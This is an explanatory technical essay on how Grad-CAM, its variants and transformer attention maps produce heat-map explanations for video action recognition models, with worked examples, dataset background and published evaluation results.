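# Grad-CAM and Attention Maps as Explanations of Video Action Recognition

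## Video classifiers and the questions a heat map can answer

Video action recognition is the task of naming the action in a short video. A trained model receives a clip of a fixed number of frames (often 8 to 32) and returns one label from a list, such as "bowling" or "playing violin". The label doesn't show what in the clip produced it, so researchers compute heat maps, which colour the regions and moments of a clip by how much they mattered to the output. Two common kinds are Grad-CAM, which uses gradients of the model's output, and attention maps, which display weights that a transformer computes while classifying the clip.

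*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses a clip of a person putting down a plate in a kitchen to show that a correct label can rest on quite different evidence. A model that labels the clip "put-down plate" may detect the plate and infer the action from context, or it may detect the downward movement and infer the object. Test-set accuracy does not distinguish these cases. A model that relies on the plate goes wrong when a hand covers it or a flat lid replaces it, whereas one that relies on the movement goes wrong when the person lowers something else or sets the plate down along an unusual path.

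We can ask three questions about the model's evidence in the clip. The first is where in the frame it lies, which could be on the plate, on the hand or on the worktop behind them. The second is when it occurs, which could be during the descent or already in the opening frame, where the plate is in view and nothing has moved. The third is what the model responds to, which could be a plate, any pale round object, a downward movement or a hand letting go.

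A saliency map is a heat map that scores each region and moment of the input by its importance to the output. It shows where and when the important input occurs but not what about it mattered, so a bright patch over the plate at the moment of contact is compatible with every answer just listed. Even appearance and movement are hard to tell apart. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) points out that a relevance map laid over a video does not show whether an area scores highly for its spatial content or for its change over time. Vasu and colleagues pair "where" with the noun and "when" with the verb. That is a sensible working assumption for kitchen clips, but location and timing can each relate to both, since the plate is visible throughout its descent and the descent happens in a particular part of the frame.

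### From frames to a class score

A video classifier receives a clip as a block of numbers with three axes (time, height and width) and three colour values at each point. Hiley and colleagues call each point a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.6 million voxels.

The frames are sampled from a longer video, and their spacing limits what any map can show. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) takes every second frame, so 32 frames span about two and a half seconds of video at 25 frames per second. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) normally takes 8 frames spaced 32 frames apart, which span about ten seconds. If the plate takes half a second to come down, the descent appears in about six frames of the denser clip but at most one of the sparser clip.

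Models turn the block into a label in two main ways. The older family is the 3D convolutional network, which uses filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides along all three axes and responds wherever the clip resembles its pattern. Its responses form a grid over time, height and width. The filter and its grid together are called a channel, and each layer has many channels that detect different features. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, whose filters cover three neighbouring frames and three by three positions. 3D filters preserve the time axis, whereas a 2D filter applied to a stack of frames would remove it after one layer by returning a single 2D picture. Between convolutions, C3D shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest response in each small block of positions. After several such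 steps, a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels has become 512 channels, each with a grid of 2 by 7 by 7. Further layers combine all these numbers into one class score per action.

The class score, or logit, is the number a class receives before the model turns its scores into probabilities. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the score of class *c*, its probability is

*p<sub>c</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*),

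where the sum runs over all classes. The distinction matters for explanations, because the probability of "put-down plate" can fall while its score stays put, simply because the score of "pick-up plate" has risen.

I3D is a deeper network of the same family. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built it by "inflating" an image classifier. They repeated each square filter along the time axis and divided its weights by the number of copies, so that a still picture repeated as a video gives the same response as the picture alone. A clip of 64 frames shrinks to a grid of 8 by 7 by 7, and a last convolution produces the class scores. Each cell in such a grid corresponds to a position in the clip but can draw on a much larger region around it. Carreira and Zisserman put the theoretical reach of a cell at the last stage of I3D at 99 frames and 539 by 539 pixels, which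 exceeds the whole training clip in every dimension. The region a cell uses in practice may be smaller, but a high value at the plate's position still need not come from the plate.

The other family, the video transformer, cuts the clip into blocks and represents each block by a vector, called a token. The "16x2" in ViViT-B/16x2, a standard version of the model by Arnab and colleagues, means that each block covers 16 by 16 pixels over 2 frames. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels therefore gives 14 × 14 × 16 = 3,136 tokens. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) uses this model, and the top tenth of tokens in its analysis is 313 tokens. Each token also carries a learned code for its position. The model adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the clip. In every layer the tokens exchange information through attention, a weighted mixing, and the class scores come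 from the final state of the class token. Arnab and colleagues also describe variants without a class token, which average the final tokens instead.

TimeSformer, by Bertasius and colleagues, makes its tokens from patches of single frames and also has a class token. The design they prefer divides attention into two steps. Each patch first exchanges information with the patches at the same position in other frames, then with the patches in its own frame. With 8 frames, this takes 206 comparisons per patch, compared with 1,569 if every token is compared with every other at once.

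*Video Swin Transformer* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) starts from much finer blocks of 4 by 4 pixels over 2 frames, which gives 50,176 tokens for a 32-frame clip. To limit computation, it applies attention only within local windows, which shift by half a window from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Deeper in the network, the model merges neighbouring tokens in space but never in time.

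| Model | Clip (frames × height × width) | Last grid (time × height × width) | Input frames per step in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 16 × 112 × 112 | 2 × 7 × 7 | 8 |
| I3D | 64 × 224 × 224 | 8 × 7 × 7 | 8 |
| ViViT-B/16x2 | 32 × 224 × 224 | 16 × 14 × 14 | 2 |
| TimeSformer | 8 × 224 × 224 | 8 × 14 × 14 | 1 |
| Video Swin | 32 × 224 × 224 | 16 × 7 × 7 | 2 |

A heat map drawn from C3D's last grid can locate evidence in time only to the first or second half of the clip. Software stretches the map over the frames, which can make the colours look smooth but doesn't make the timing more precise.

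Two common practices also affect what a map explains. Benchmark accuracies usually come from averaging a model's scores over several clips and crops of one video. Liu and colleagues average twelve, and Arnab and colleagues average four by default. A map explains only one of these passes, and the published label may depend more on another. Researchers also often start from weights trained on still images, which I3D and the three transformers all allow. Training on video then begins with detectors for things that appear in photographs, and how much more the model needs to learn depends on the dataset.

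### What the datasets demand

Kinetics-400 is the usual training set. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, for 400 actions. Some classes differ only in the object ("playing violin", "playing trumpet"), others only in what a person does with it ("dribbling basketball", "dunking basketball"), and recognizing "headbanging" takes more than one frame. To find the action in a long video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers over individual frames and cut the clip around the strongest responses. Crowd workers then confirmed the action. Selecting clips with image classifiers probably favored actions that can be recognized from a single frame. The labels are also incomplete. A clip of somebody texting while driving shows two Kinetics classes but will probably be labeled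 with only one.

UCF-101 is older and smaller, with 13,320 clips of 101 actions. Kay and colleagues count only about 2,500 source videos, and seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair. Scene and objects are strong cues to the action in this dataset. Carreira and Zisserman applied an image network to 25 separate frames and averaged its predictions, which ignores the order of the frames, and reached 83.6% on UCF-101. I3D, using the same colour frames without a separate motion input, reached 84.5%. On Kinetics the gap was wider, 62.2% against 71.1%.

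Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) created Something-Something in reaction to datasets of this sort, complaining in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* that one cropped image is often enough to predict the label fairly accurately. They gave crowd workers templates such as "Picking [something] up" or "Dropping [something] into [something]" and let them choose the objects and film the action. Because a shoe can appear in almost any class, its presence does little to predict the label. The second version, Something-Something V2, has 174 classes and about 220,000 videos of two to six seconds. Frame order matters in this dataset, as it seldom does in Kinetics. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* that picking an object up and placing it down can consist of the same frames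 in opposite order.

Bertasius and colleagues compared the two demands directly by training a version of TimeSformer in which attention never crosses from one frame to another. On Kinetics-400 its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the divided design, at 76.9% against 78.0%. The gap was much larger on Something-Something V2, where it scored 36.6% against 59.5%. These figures show how well a model can do on each dataset without attention between frames, but not whether a particular model trained on Kinetics ignores movement. People use heat maps to try to find that out.

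EPIC-Kitchens and EGTEA Gaze+ contain videos of kitchen activities filmed from the wearer's point of view, and each label has a verb and a noun. EPIC-Kitchens-100, the larger edition, has about 90,000 clips from 100 hours of video; Vasu and colleagues use the earlier EPIC-Kitchens-55. A model for these datasets typically has two outputs, one for verbs such as "put-down" and one for nouns such as "plate", so an explanation can include a separate map for each score. In Something-Something V2, the class is a single phrase, so its score can't be split this way.

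### What kind of explanation a map is

Grad-CAM and attention maps are post-hoc explanations, computed for an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. DANCE, a system that Vasu and colleagues contrast with their own, retrains the classifier so that every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts. Clusters of body poses represent motion, and objects listed by a language model represent the setting. The resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, not to one already in use, and are limited to the concepts supplied. A post-hoc method needs no retraining, but it is not guaranteed to describe the model's computation correctly. Attention maps fit the post-hoc category less clearly than Grad-CAM, because the attention weights are part of the model's own computation and only the choice of which layer and token to display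 comes afterwards.

A map also explains only one prediction. The map for the plate clip is not enough to support a claim about how the model handles "put-down" in general. Saha and colleagues regard this as a serious practical limit of Grad-CAM, because a person can scan a batch of images at a glance but has to watch videos one by one. Concept methods, which look for properties such as "racket" or "downward movement" inside the model, often aim to explain a whole class or the whole model across inputs.

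An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. Suppose the kitchen model relies on the draining rack beside the sink, because most plates in its training clips ended up there. A map that highlights the plate and the hand would convince nearly everyone even though it is wrong, while a faithful map, which highlights the rack, would look like a malfunction.

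Hiley and colleagues remark that explanations of video models often seem an afterthought, added to justify a method that already has its benchmark score. Pictures chosen for that purpose are likely to look plausible. Researchers can check whether a map falls where the wearer of an EGTEA Gaze+ camera was looking, but agreement only shows that the map resembles a person's attention. To learn whether the model used the region, researchers have to change something in the clip or inside the model and see how the class score changes.

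## How Grad-CAM produces a heat map for a video

Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the channel grids that a network computes shortly before it scores the classes. It sums the grids, giving more weight to channels that raise the class score. Researchers first used it on photographs, and *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) describes extending such methods along the time axis as a common strategy in video recognition. A 3D network treats time as one more axis, but the extension still involves a choice about averaging that can change which moments the map marks.

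### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced a simpler predecessor called class activation mapping, or CAM. It works only for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolution, such a network averages each channel's grid, a step known as global average pooling, which leaves one number per channel. A single linear layer then multiplies each number by a weight that belongs to the class and adds up the products. For a photograph, let *A<sub>k</sub>(i,j)* be the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *w<sub>k</sub>* the class's weight for that channel and *N* the number of cells in the grid. Apart from a constant, the class score is

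*s<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* · (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *A<sub>k</sub>(i,j)*.

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so we can add up the channels first, separately at each cell:

*M(i,j)* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* *A<sub>k</sub>(i,j)*.

This grid *M* is the class activation map. Suppose a cell has activation 3 in a channel for plates, whose weight is 2, and activation 1 in a channel for water taps, whose weight is −1. Its value in the map is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The average of *M* over all cells is the class score, so CAM involves no approximation up to this point.

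Zhou and colleagues include two examples of human actions in still photographs. The map for "brushing teeth" highlights the toothbrush and the map for "cutting trees" highlights the chainsaw, rather than the person using it. The map also depends on the class. For one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" covers the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

Many networks don't end this way, so to use CAM on them researchers have to replace the last layers and retrain. When Zhou and colleagues did this to VGGnet, an image classifier, its error on the ImageNet photographs rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The resulting map explains the rebuilt network, so it is of little use to someone who wants to understand the original.

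### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the channel weights from gradients instead of from the last layer, so the network no longer needs special final layers.

To make a heat map, we first choose a layer and a class. Selvaraju and colleagues usually use the last convolutional layer, because later layers respond to more class-specific features and the fully connected layers after it do not preserve position. When they used shallower layers, the maps for different classes were harder to tell apart. We can choose a class other than the predicted one, such as "pick-up plate" for a clip that the model labels "put-down plate", and comparing the maps for the two classes may be more informative than looking at either alone.

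Next, the network processes the clip as usual, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the chosen layer. If the gradient is 3 at some cell, raising the activation there by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score rather than the probability, so the heat map can't highlight a cell merely because its activation lowers the score of another class, such as "pick-up plate".

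Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel. It multiplies each grid by its channel's weight and adds the results cell by cell, as CAM does with the weights of the last layer.

The next step sets all negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that these cells probably belong to other categories, and they report that without this step the maps sometimes covered more than the class in question and located objects less well. However, the step also makes cells that counted against the class look as dark as cells that had no bearing on the score. For "put-down", a moment when the hand seems to lift the plate might count against the class.

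Finally, software enlarges the small grid to the size of the input by interpolation, scales its values to between 0 and 1 and overlays them on the video as colours. This scaling makes the brightest spot in every clip equally bright, whether the evidence is weak or strong, so brightness can't be compared between clips.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest region of each map and compared them with hand-drawn boxes around the object. The boxes failed to match for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 network, and for 57.2% with CAM on the rebuilt version. Grad-CAM therefore found objects about as well as CAM, without reducing classification accuracy.

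### Averaging over the clip or at each moment

For a video, each channel's grid has *T* time steps, *H* rows and *W* columns. Let *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)* be the gradient of the class score with respect to *A<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*. The most direct extension averages over all three axes,

*a<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*THW*) Σ<sub>t,i,j</sub> *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*,

and the map is

*M(t,i,j)* = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *a<sub>k</sub>* *A<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*).

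Each channel keeps the same weight for the whole clip. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, who used Grad-CAM to compare I3D with a recurrent network, average over space only:

*a<sub>k</sub>(t)* = (1/*HW*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*,

*M(t,i,j)* = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *a<sub>k</sub>(t)* *A<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*).

A channel can now have a large weight at one time step and a small or negative weight at the next.

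Averaging gradients over the whole clip can hide moments when a channel counts against a class. Suppose a channel has one cell at each of two moments, with an activation of 2 at both and a gradient of 3 at the first and −1 at the second. The channel might respond to a hand touching a plate, which supports "put-down plate" at the start of the clip and "pick-up plate" at the end. Whole-clip averaging gives a weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and a map of (2, 2). Both moments look equally important, although a stronger response at the second would lower the "put-down plate" score. With a separate weight for each moment, the products are 6 and −2, and Grad-CAM sets the negative value to zero, so the map is (6, 0).

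Using separate weights for each time step solves the problem only along the time axis. Suppose the two cells are side by side in one frame, one on the plate and one on the draining rack, with the same activations and gradients as before. The spatial average of the gradients is again 1, so the map marks the rack as strongly as the plate.

A published heat map doesn't show which averaging rule produced it, and descriptions often leave the rule out. *Visual explanation for video recognition*, an early post on Grad-CAM for clips from Something-Something, explains that the gradients serve as weights for the activation maps but not whether they are averaged over time. This omission may be tolerable for claims about where the model's evidence is, but claims about when it occurs can depend on the rule.

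### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the averaging itself. Once a channel has a single weight, its contribution to the map must follow the pattern of its own grid, either as it stands or with all signs reversed. Gradients may call for some cells to count more than others, or to count against the class, but the average removes that information. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the average and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

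*M(t,i,j)* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)* *A<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*.

In the example with two moments, this gives (6, −2), which keeps the evidence against the class unless a later step removes it for display. The plate and the draining rack also receive 6 and −2. The formula works for grids with any number of axes, so video needs no special rule.

Draelos and Carin prove that for some networks this map is exact. The proof requires a network in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, and a map computed at that last convolutional layer. The class score is then

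*s<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k,t,i,j</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)* *A<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)* + *b*,

with a separate weight for every cell of every channel and a constant *b*. The gradient with respect to an activation is simply its weight, so HiResCAM's products are the very terms that the network adds up to obtain the score. If the example came from such a network, the channel would contribute 6 − 2 = 4 to the score. The whole-clip map also adds up to 4, but it divides the amount equally between a moment that contributed 6 and one that took away 2.

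The argument fails when further nonlinear layers lie between the grid and the score. The gradient then describes the effect of a very small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate as the activation falls to zero, which may not be true. Draelos and Carin therefore claim no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, and they know of no gradient method that has one for every architecture and layer.

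When a network ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, as CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives essentially the same map as HiResCAM and CAM, whether it averages gradients over the whole clip or over each frame. The pooling weights every cell equally, so the gradient is *w<sub>k</sub>*/*THW* throughout channel *k*, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The only differences are a common factor, which disappears when the values are scaled, and the treatment of negative cells.

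This limits the proof's practical value for the usual video networks. R(2+1)D, a 3D network that splits each filter into a spatial part and a temporal part, has the CAM ending, so Grad-CAM at its last layer is already exact in this sense. C3D has several fully connected layers, so neither method has a guarantee. HiResCAM has a proven advantage only for networks that feed the unpooled grid into one linear layer. Draelos and Carin had to alter two standard image networks to get examples of this design.

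The guarantee also applies only to the cells of the last grid. A cell's value can depend on much more of the clip than the cell's own position, so knowing exactly how much the cell added to the score doesn't tell us which pixels produced its value.

Draelos and Carin tested the methods on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection. For every class, HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was zero, which was guaranteed because their proof defines those locations. Grad-CAM's distance was always above zero. In a more informative comparison, 42 crowd workers judged the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they found Grad-CAM's maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM's maps therefore looked more plausible in this setting, although they were provably less faithful to the model.

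There is no corresponding test on video. The nearest case is a set of chest CT scans, whose third axis is depth rather than time. Draelos and Carin show two lung findings for which HiResCAM marks the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM marks the heart and the body wall. These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often Grad-CAM goes wrong along a third axis.

### How coarse the map is

*SWAG-V*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, lists the final grid as 7 by 7 by 2 for I3D and R(2+1)D, and 14 by 14 by 2 for C3D. However, the C3D design published by Tran and colleagues also produces a 7 by 7 by 2 grid for clips of 112 by 112 pixels, the size used in *SWAG-V*. A 16-frame clip of that size contains 200,704 pixels in total, and a 7 by 7 by 2 grid has 98 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels over 8 frames.

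Software then has to fill 16 frames from two time steps. Suppose a cell has the value 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. Linear interpolation places these values at the middle of each half of the clip and fades between them, so the map shows about 0.81 at frame 6, 0.56 at frame 8 and 0.19 at frame 11. The network computed only the 1 and the 0, and the same fade would appear whether the evidence lay in a single frame or in all of the first eight. A viewer may still mistake the fade for a sign that the model's evidence weakened gradually as the plate came down. The smooth outline around a hand is also a product of interpolation, which fills in the values between the centres of neighbouring cells.

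Zhou and colleagues had already found that the size of the grid affects how well a map locates objects in photographs. They removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its last grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. CAM then failed to locate the object among its five best guesses in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, even though the altered network classified images slightly less accurately.

Some researchers have altered video networks in a similar way to gain time steps. Mänttäri and colleagues made I3D shrink the time axis less, keeping one step for every two frames instead of every eight, which gives 8 steps for their 16-frame clips. The post *Visual explanation for video recognition* uses an inflated image classifier that keeps all 16 steps, so its final grid is 16 by 7 by 7. Its clips are sampled at four frames per second, so each step corresponds to a quarter of a second. The post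 shows good, middling and bad examples and concludes that the model has mostly learned to follow the object, though it doesn't measure this.

Both solutions require training a network with the altered design, so they can't sharpen the map of a model already in use. The extra time steps are also not fully independent, because each cell still depends on frames before and after its own.

### What the variants change

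*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different weakness of averaging. For example, on a grid of 80 cells, three channels might respond to three parts of the same object, the first in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2. If the gradient is 1 wherever a channel responds and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small parts nearly vanish from the map. In a video, a channel that responds only at the moment the plate touches the worktop would get a similarly small weight when gradients are averaged over the whole clip.

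Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. The general formula uses second and third derivatives of the score. For a network built from linear layers and rectifiers (functions that set negative values to zero), with an exponential applied to the class score, it simplifies. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the sum of channel *k*'s activations over its grid, the weight is proportional to

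Σ<sub>t,i,j</sub> max(0, *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*) / (2 + *S<sub>k</sub>* *g<sub>k</sub>(t,i,j)*).

With activations of 1, the three channels now receive about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the small parts stay visible. But each channel still has one weight for the whole clip, so in the example with gradients 3 and −1, Grad-CAM++ also marks both moments equally. The −1 also no longer lowers the weight.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on C3D, trained on Sports-1M, a collection of more than a million YouTube videos with 487 sports labels. For 3,000 videos, they multiplied the clip by its heat map, which darkens everything the map doesn't mark, and ran the result through the network again. Confidence in the predicted sport fell by an average of 59.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 95.3% with Grad-CAM. The fall was smaller with Grad-CAM++ in 94% of the videos. However, the test favours maps that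 highlight more of the clip, since a map that was fully bright everywhere would leave the clip unchanged and produce no fall. Grad-CAM++ is designed to cover more of the object than Grad-CAM does.

*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) returns to CAM's weights, so it needs no gradients, but the network must have a single linear layer at the end. The method takes that layer's weights for the chosen class, discards channels whose weight is below a threshold, adds up the rest and enlarges the sum to the size of the clip using smooth curves called splines. Because it discards low-weight channels, evidence against the class can't cancel evidence for it at the same cell.

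*Saliency Tubes* evaluates its method through examples. In a tai chi clip, the map is bright during a backward step and a movement of the left hand but not during the forward step between them. In a kitchen clip labelled "open door", the map is bright first on the hand and then on the moving door, and the area where the door was stays bright after the door has left the picture. Stergiou and colleagues take this lingering brightness as a sign that the network responds to the area of the motion. It could also come from cells that draw on earlier frames, or from stretching a short grid over the clip, and the example can't distinguish between these explanations.

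All the methods so far stop at one layer. In *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) propose Class Feature Pyramids, a method that works backwards through several layers. It multiplies the class's weights by the last layer's activations and keeps the channels whose result exceeds a threshold. For each of these channels, it uses the filter that produced it to find which channels of the previous layer contributed most, then repeats the step one layer further down. To keep this fast, it averages filters and activations over space and time before comparing them. The user can then view the grid of a single channel, which isn't visible in Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM adds the channels' grids together.

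The method does this extra work because similar classes share most of their strong channels, so their maps at the last layer look alike. In one EPIC-Kitchens clip labelled "insert", the network predicts "put", and the maps for the two verbs overlap almost completely. Stergiou and colleagues conclude that the network separates the verbs through channels too weak to pass the threshold. If so, the method leaves out the channels that decided the label. The researchers applied the method to six 3D networks and five datasets but measured only its speed, which was between 21 and 70 milliseconds for a search through three layers. Whether the selected channels matter to the prediction remains untested.

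Hartley and colleagues' method, SWAG-V, avoids the coarse grid by computing gradients all the way back to the pixels. This gives a value for every point in the clip, but the result looks like noise. SWAG-V therefore divides the clip into about 120 superpixels, patches of similar colour that extend over several frames, and gives each patch the average gradient inside it. A patch can follow a moving arm, unlike a block of 16 by 16 pixels over 8 frames. In one version, shown in the table below, the gradients also help set the patch boundaries.

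Hartley and colleagues compared the methods on 18,362 clips from Kinetics-400, ranking the points of each clip by importance. In the deletion test, they removed the highest-ranked points step by step and recorded the model's confidence, so a low area under the curve (AUC) is good. In the insertion test, they started from a blank clip and restored the highest-ranked points first, so a high AUC is good. They also checked, on 10,704 clips from UCF-101, whether a box drawn from the map overlapped the box annotators had drawn around the action. As a baseline, they used a map that is always brightest at the centre of the frame.

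| Method | Deletion AUC, C3D / R(2+1)D (lower is better) | Insertion AUC, C3D / R(2+1)D (higher is better) | Location errors, C3D / R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of frame | 0.153 / 0.167 | 0.264 / 0.304 | 87.9% / 87.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.157 / 0.118 | 0.313 / 0.447 | 90.6% / 85.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.136 / 0.125 | 0.315 / 0.422 | 90.2% / 85.4% |
| Saliency Tubes | not applicable / 0.118 | not applicable / 0.447 | not applicable / 85.6% |
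| SWAG-V (image and gradients) | 0.087 / 0.111 | 0.314 / 0.381 | 73.0% / 70.0% |

Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes have identical deletion and insertion scores on R(2+1)D, as expected from the algebra of the network's final layers. Grad-CAM++ shows little of the advantage it had on Sports-1M. It is slightly better than Grad-CAM on C3D and slightly worse on R(2+1)D, which supports the suspicion that the earlier test rewarded larger maps.

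On C3D, Grad-CAM does no better at deletion than pointing at the centre of the frame, and it is worse at locating the action. Hartley and colleagues suggest that its location scores are poor because the map is stretched in time and so can't follow a moving person. SWAG-V makes far fewer location errors, but its patches follow colour boundaries, so they will tend to fit people and objects whatever the model uses. Draelos and Carin also warn against judging an explanation by its overlap with an object.

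SWAG-V's lower deletion scores are better evidence, but Hartley and colleagues chose the number of patches and other settings by optimising deletion and insertion together on R(2+1)D. Grad-CAM has no such settings, and even so it has the better insertion score on that network. SWAG-V also relies on guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that, as Draelos and Carin note, can produce convincing pictures even from a network with randomised weights. SWAG-V is slower, at 0.74 seconds per clip on R(2+1)D compared with 0.15 for Grad-CAM, but the difference is not a serious objection.

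### Grad-CAM on a video transformer

A transformer has no convolutional channels, but Grad-CAM can use its tokens instead. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the different ways researchers have done this, describes the usual method for video. The method arranges the tokens in a grid of time, height and width, and treats each position in a token's vector as a channel. The remaining steps can be the same as for a 3D network.

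Selvaraju and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to activations that have passed through a rectifier, so zero means that the channel detected nothing. When tokens replace these activations, the values can be negative and zero no longer has that meaning. A negative value multiplied by a negative weight is positive and makes the cell brighter, although it is hard to say what the model detected there.

Choosing the layer also takes more care. In a ViViT model with a class token, the classifier uses only that token's final state, so the gradients for the other tokens' final states are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed from them is blank. One remedy is to compute the map from the tokens as they enter the last attention layer, where they still affect the class token. Tokens that the class token hardly attends to have gradients close to zero there, so the map partly reflects the attention weights of that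 one layer. At an earlier layer, the gradients also include the tokens' effects on one another before the last attention layer, and the map may look quite different.

Another remedy replaces the token vectors with the class token's attention weights in the final layer and combines those weights with gradients. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* describes this as a practical answer to the lack of gradients rather than a method derived from Grad-CAM's original reasoning, and classes it as a separate variant from the token-vector version. Two papers may therefore both report "Grad-CAM" for the same transformer but have computed different quantities.

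Models that average their final tokens instead of using a class token avoid the problem of blank maps. If a single linear layer follows the average, every token has the same gradient, and the map again divides the score exactly among the tokens, as in CAM. But each token has already exchanged information with many others, so its share of the score may come from other parts of the clip.

*Insights from Visual Cognition* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the last layer of Video Swin and of a new transformer, using one clip in which the camera moves and another in which the object moves. The new model's map follows the motion, while Video Swin's stays at the centre of the frame throughout, which the paper presents as a weakness. But Video Swin's last grid is 7 by 7 tokens in each frame, the same size as its usual attention window, so the central tokens can collect information from the entire frame.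 The map could stay at the centre because the model ignores the motion or because it collects information about the motion in the central tokens.

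## How attention maps are drawn from video transformers

A video transformer computes its attention weights while it classifies a clip, so an attention map needs no gradients and almost no extra computation. Software saves the weights, selects some of them and lays them over the frames. The selection matters because a standard ViViT model computes more than a billion attention weights for each clip, while a map displays about three thousand numbers.

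### What one weight measures

In each layer, the model multiplies every token by learned matrices to obtain three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others to decide how much of each value to add to that token. Arnab and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*,

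where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. The weight with which token *i* draws on token *j* is

*α<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>m</sub>* / √*d*),

and token *i* receives the mixture Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*.

Suppose a token can draw on only three others, which cover the plate, the hand and the draining rack, and its query-key scores for them are 2, 1 and 0 after division by √*d*. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight depends on all the scores because the weights must add up to one. If the rack's score rose to 2, the plate's weight would fall to 0.42 even though nothing about the plate had changed. The weights add up to one even when no token in the clip is relevant.

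A layer performs this computation several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called a head. ViViT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads. With 3,136 tokens from the clip and one class token, each head produces a table of 3,137 by 3,137 weights, where each weight describes how much one token contributes to another in that head. The whole model produces about 1.4 billion of these weights.

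### Drawing a map from the class token's row

Most maps start from the class token, because the class scores depend on its final state. Its row in one head of ViViT-B/16x2 contains 3,137 weights, including one for the token itself. Software drops that weight, arranges the rest in a grid of 16 time steps by 14 rows by 14 columns, and enlarges the grid to 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. This map is finer in both space and time than a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of I3D.

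As with Grad-CAM, software usually rescales the values before colouring them, which hides the class token's weight on itself and how uneven the weights are. If the class token's weight on itself is 0.9, the whole map shows only the remaining 0.1. An even spread would give every token about 0.0003, but after rescaling, a map whose highest value is 0.0005 can look as concentrated as one whose highest value is 0.05.

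The researcher also has to choose which heads and which layer to show. Averaging over heads is common, but some researchers show a single head that seems interesting, as Chereddy does with one whose attention follows a bowling ball to the pins. Finding a head that follows the action isn't surprising when there are 144 to choose from, so readers should know how many the researcher inspected before choosing it.

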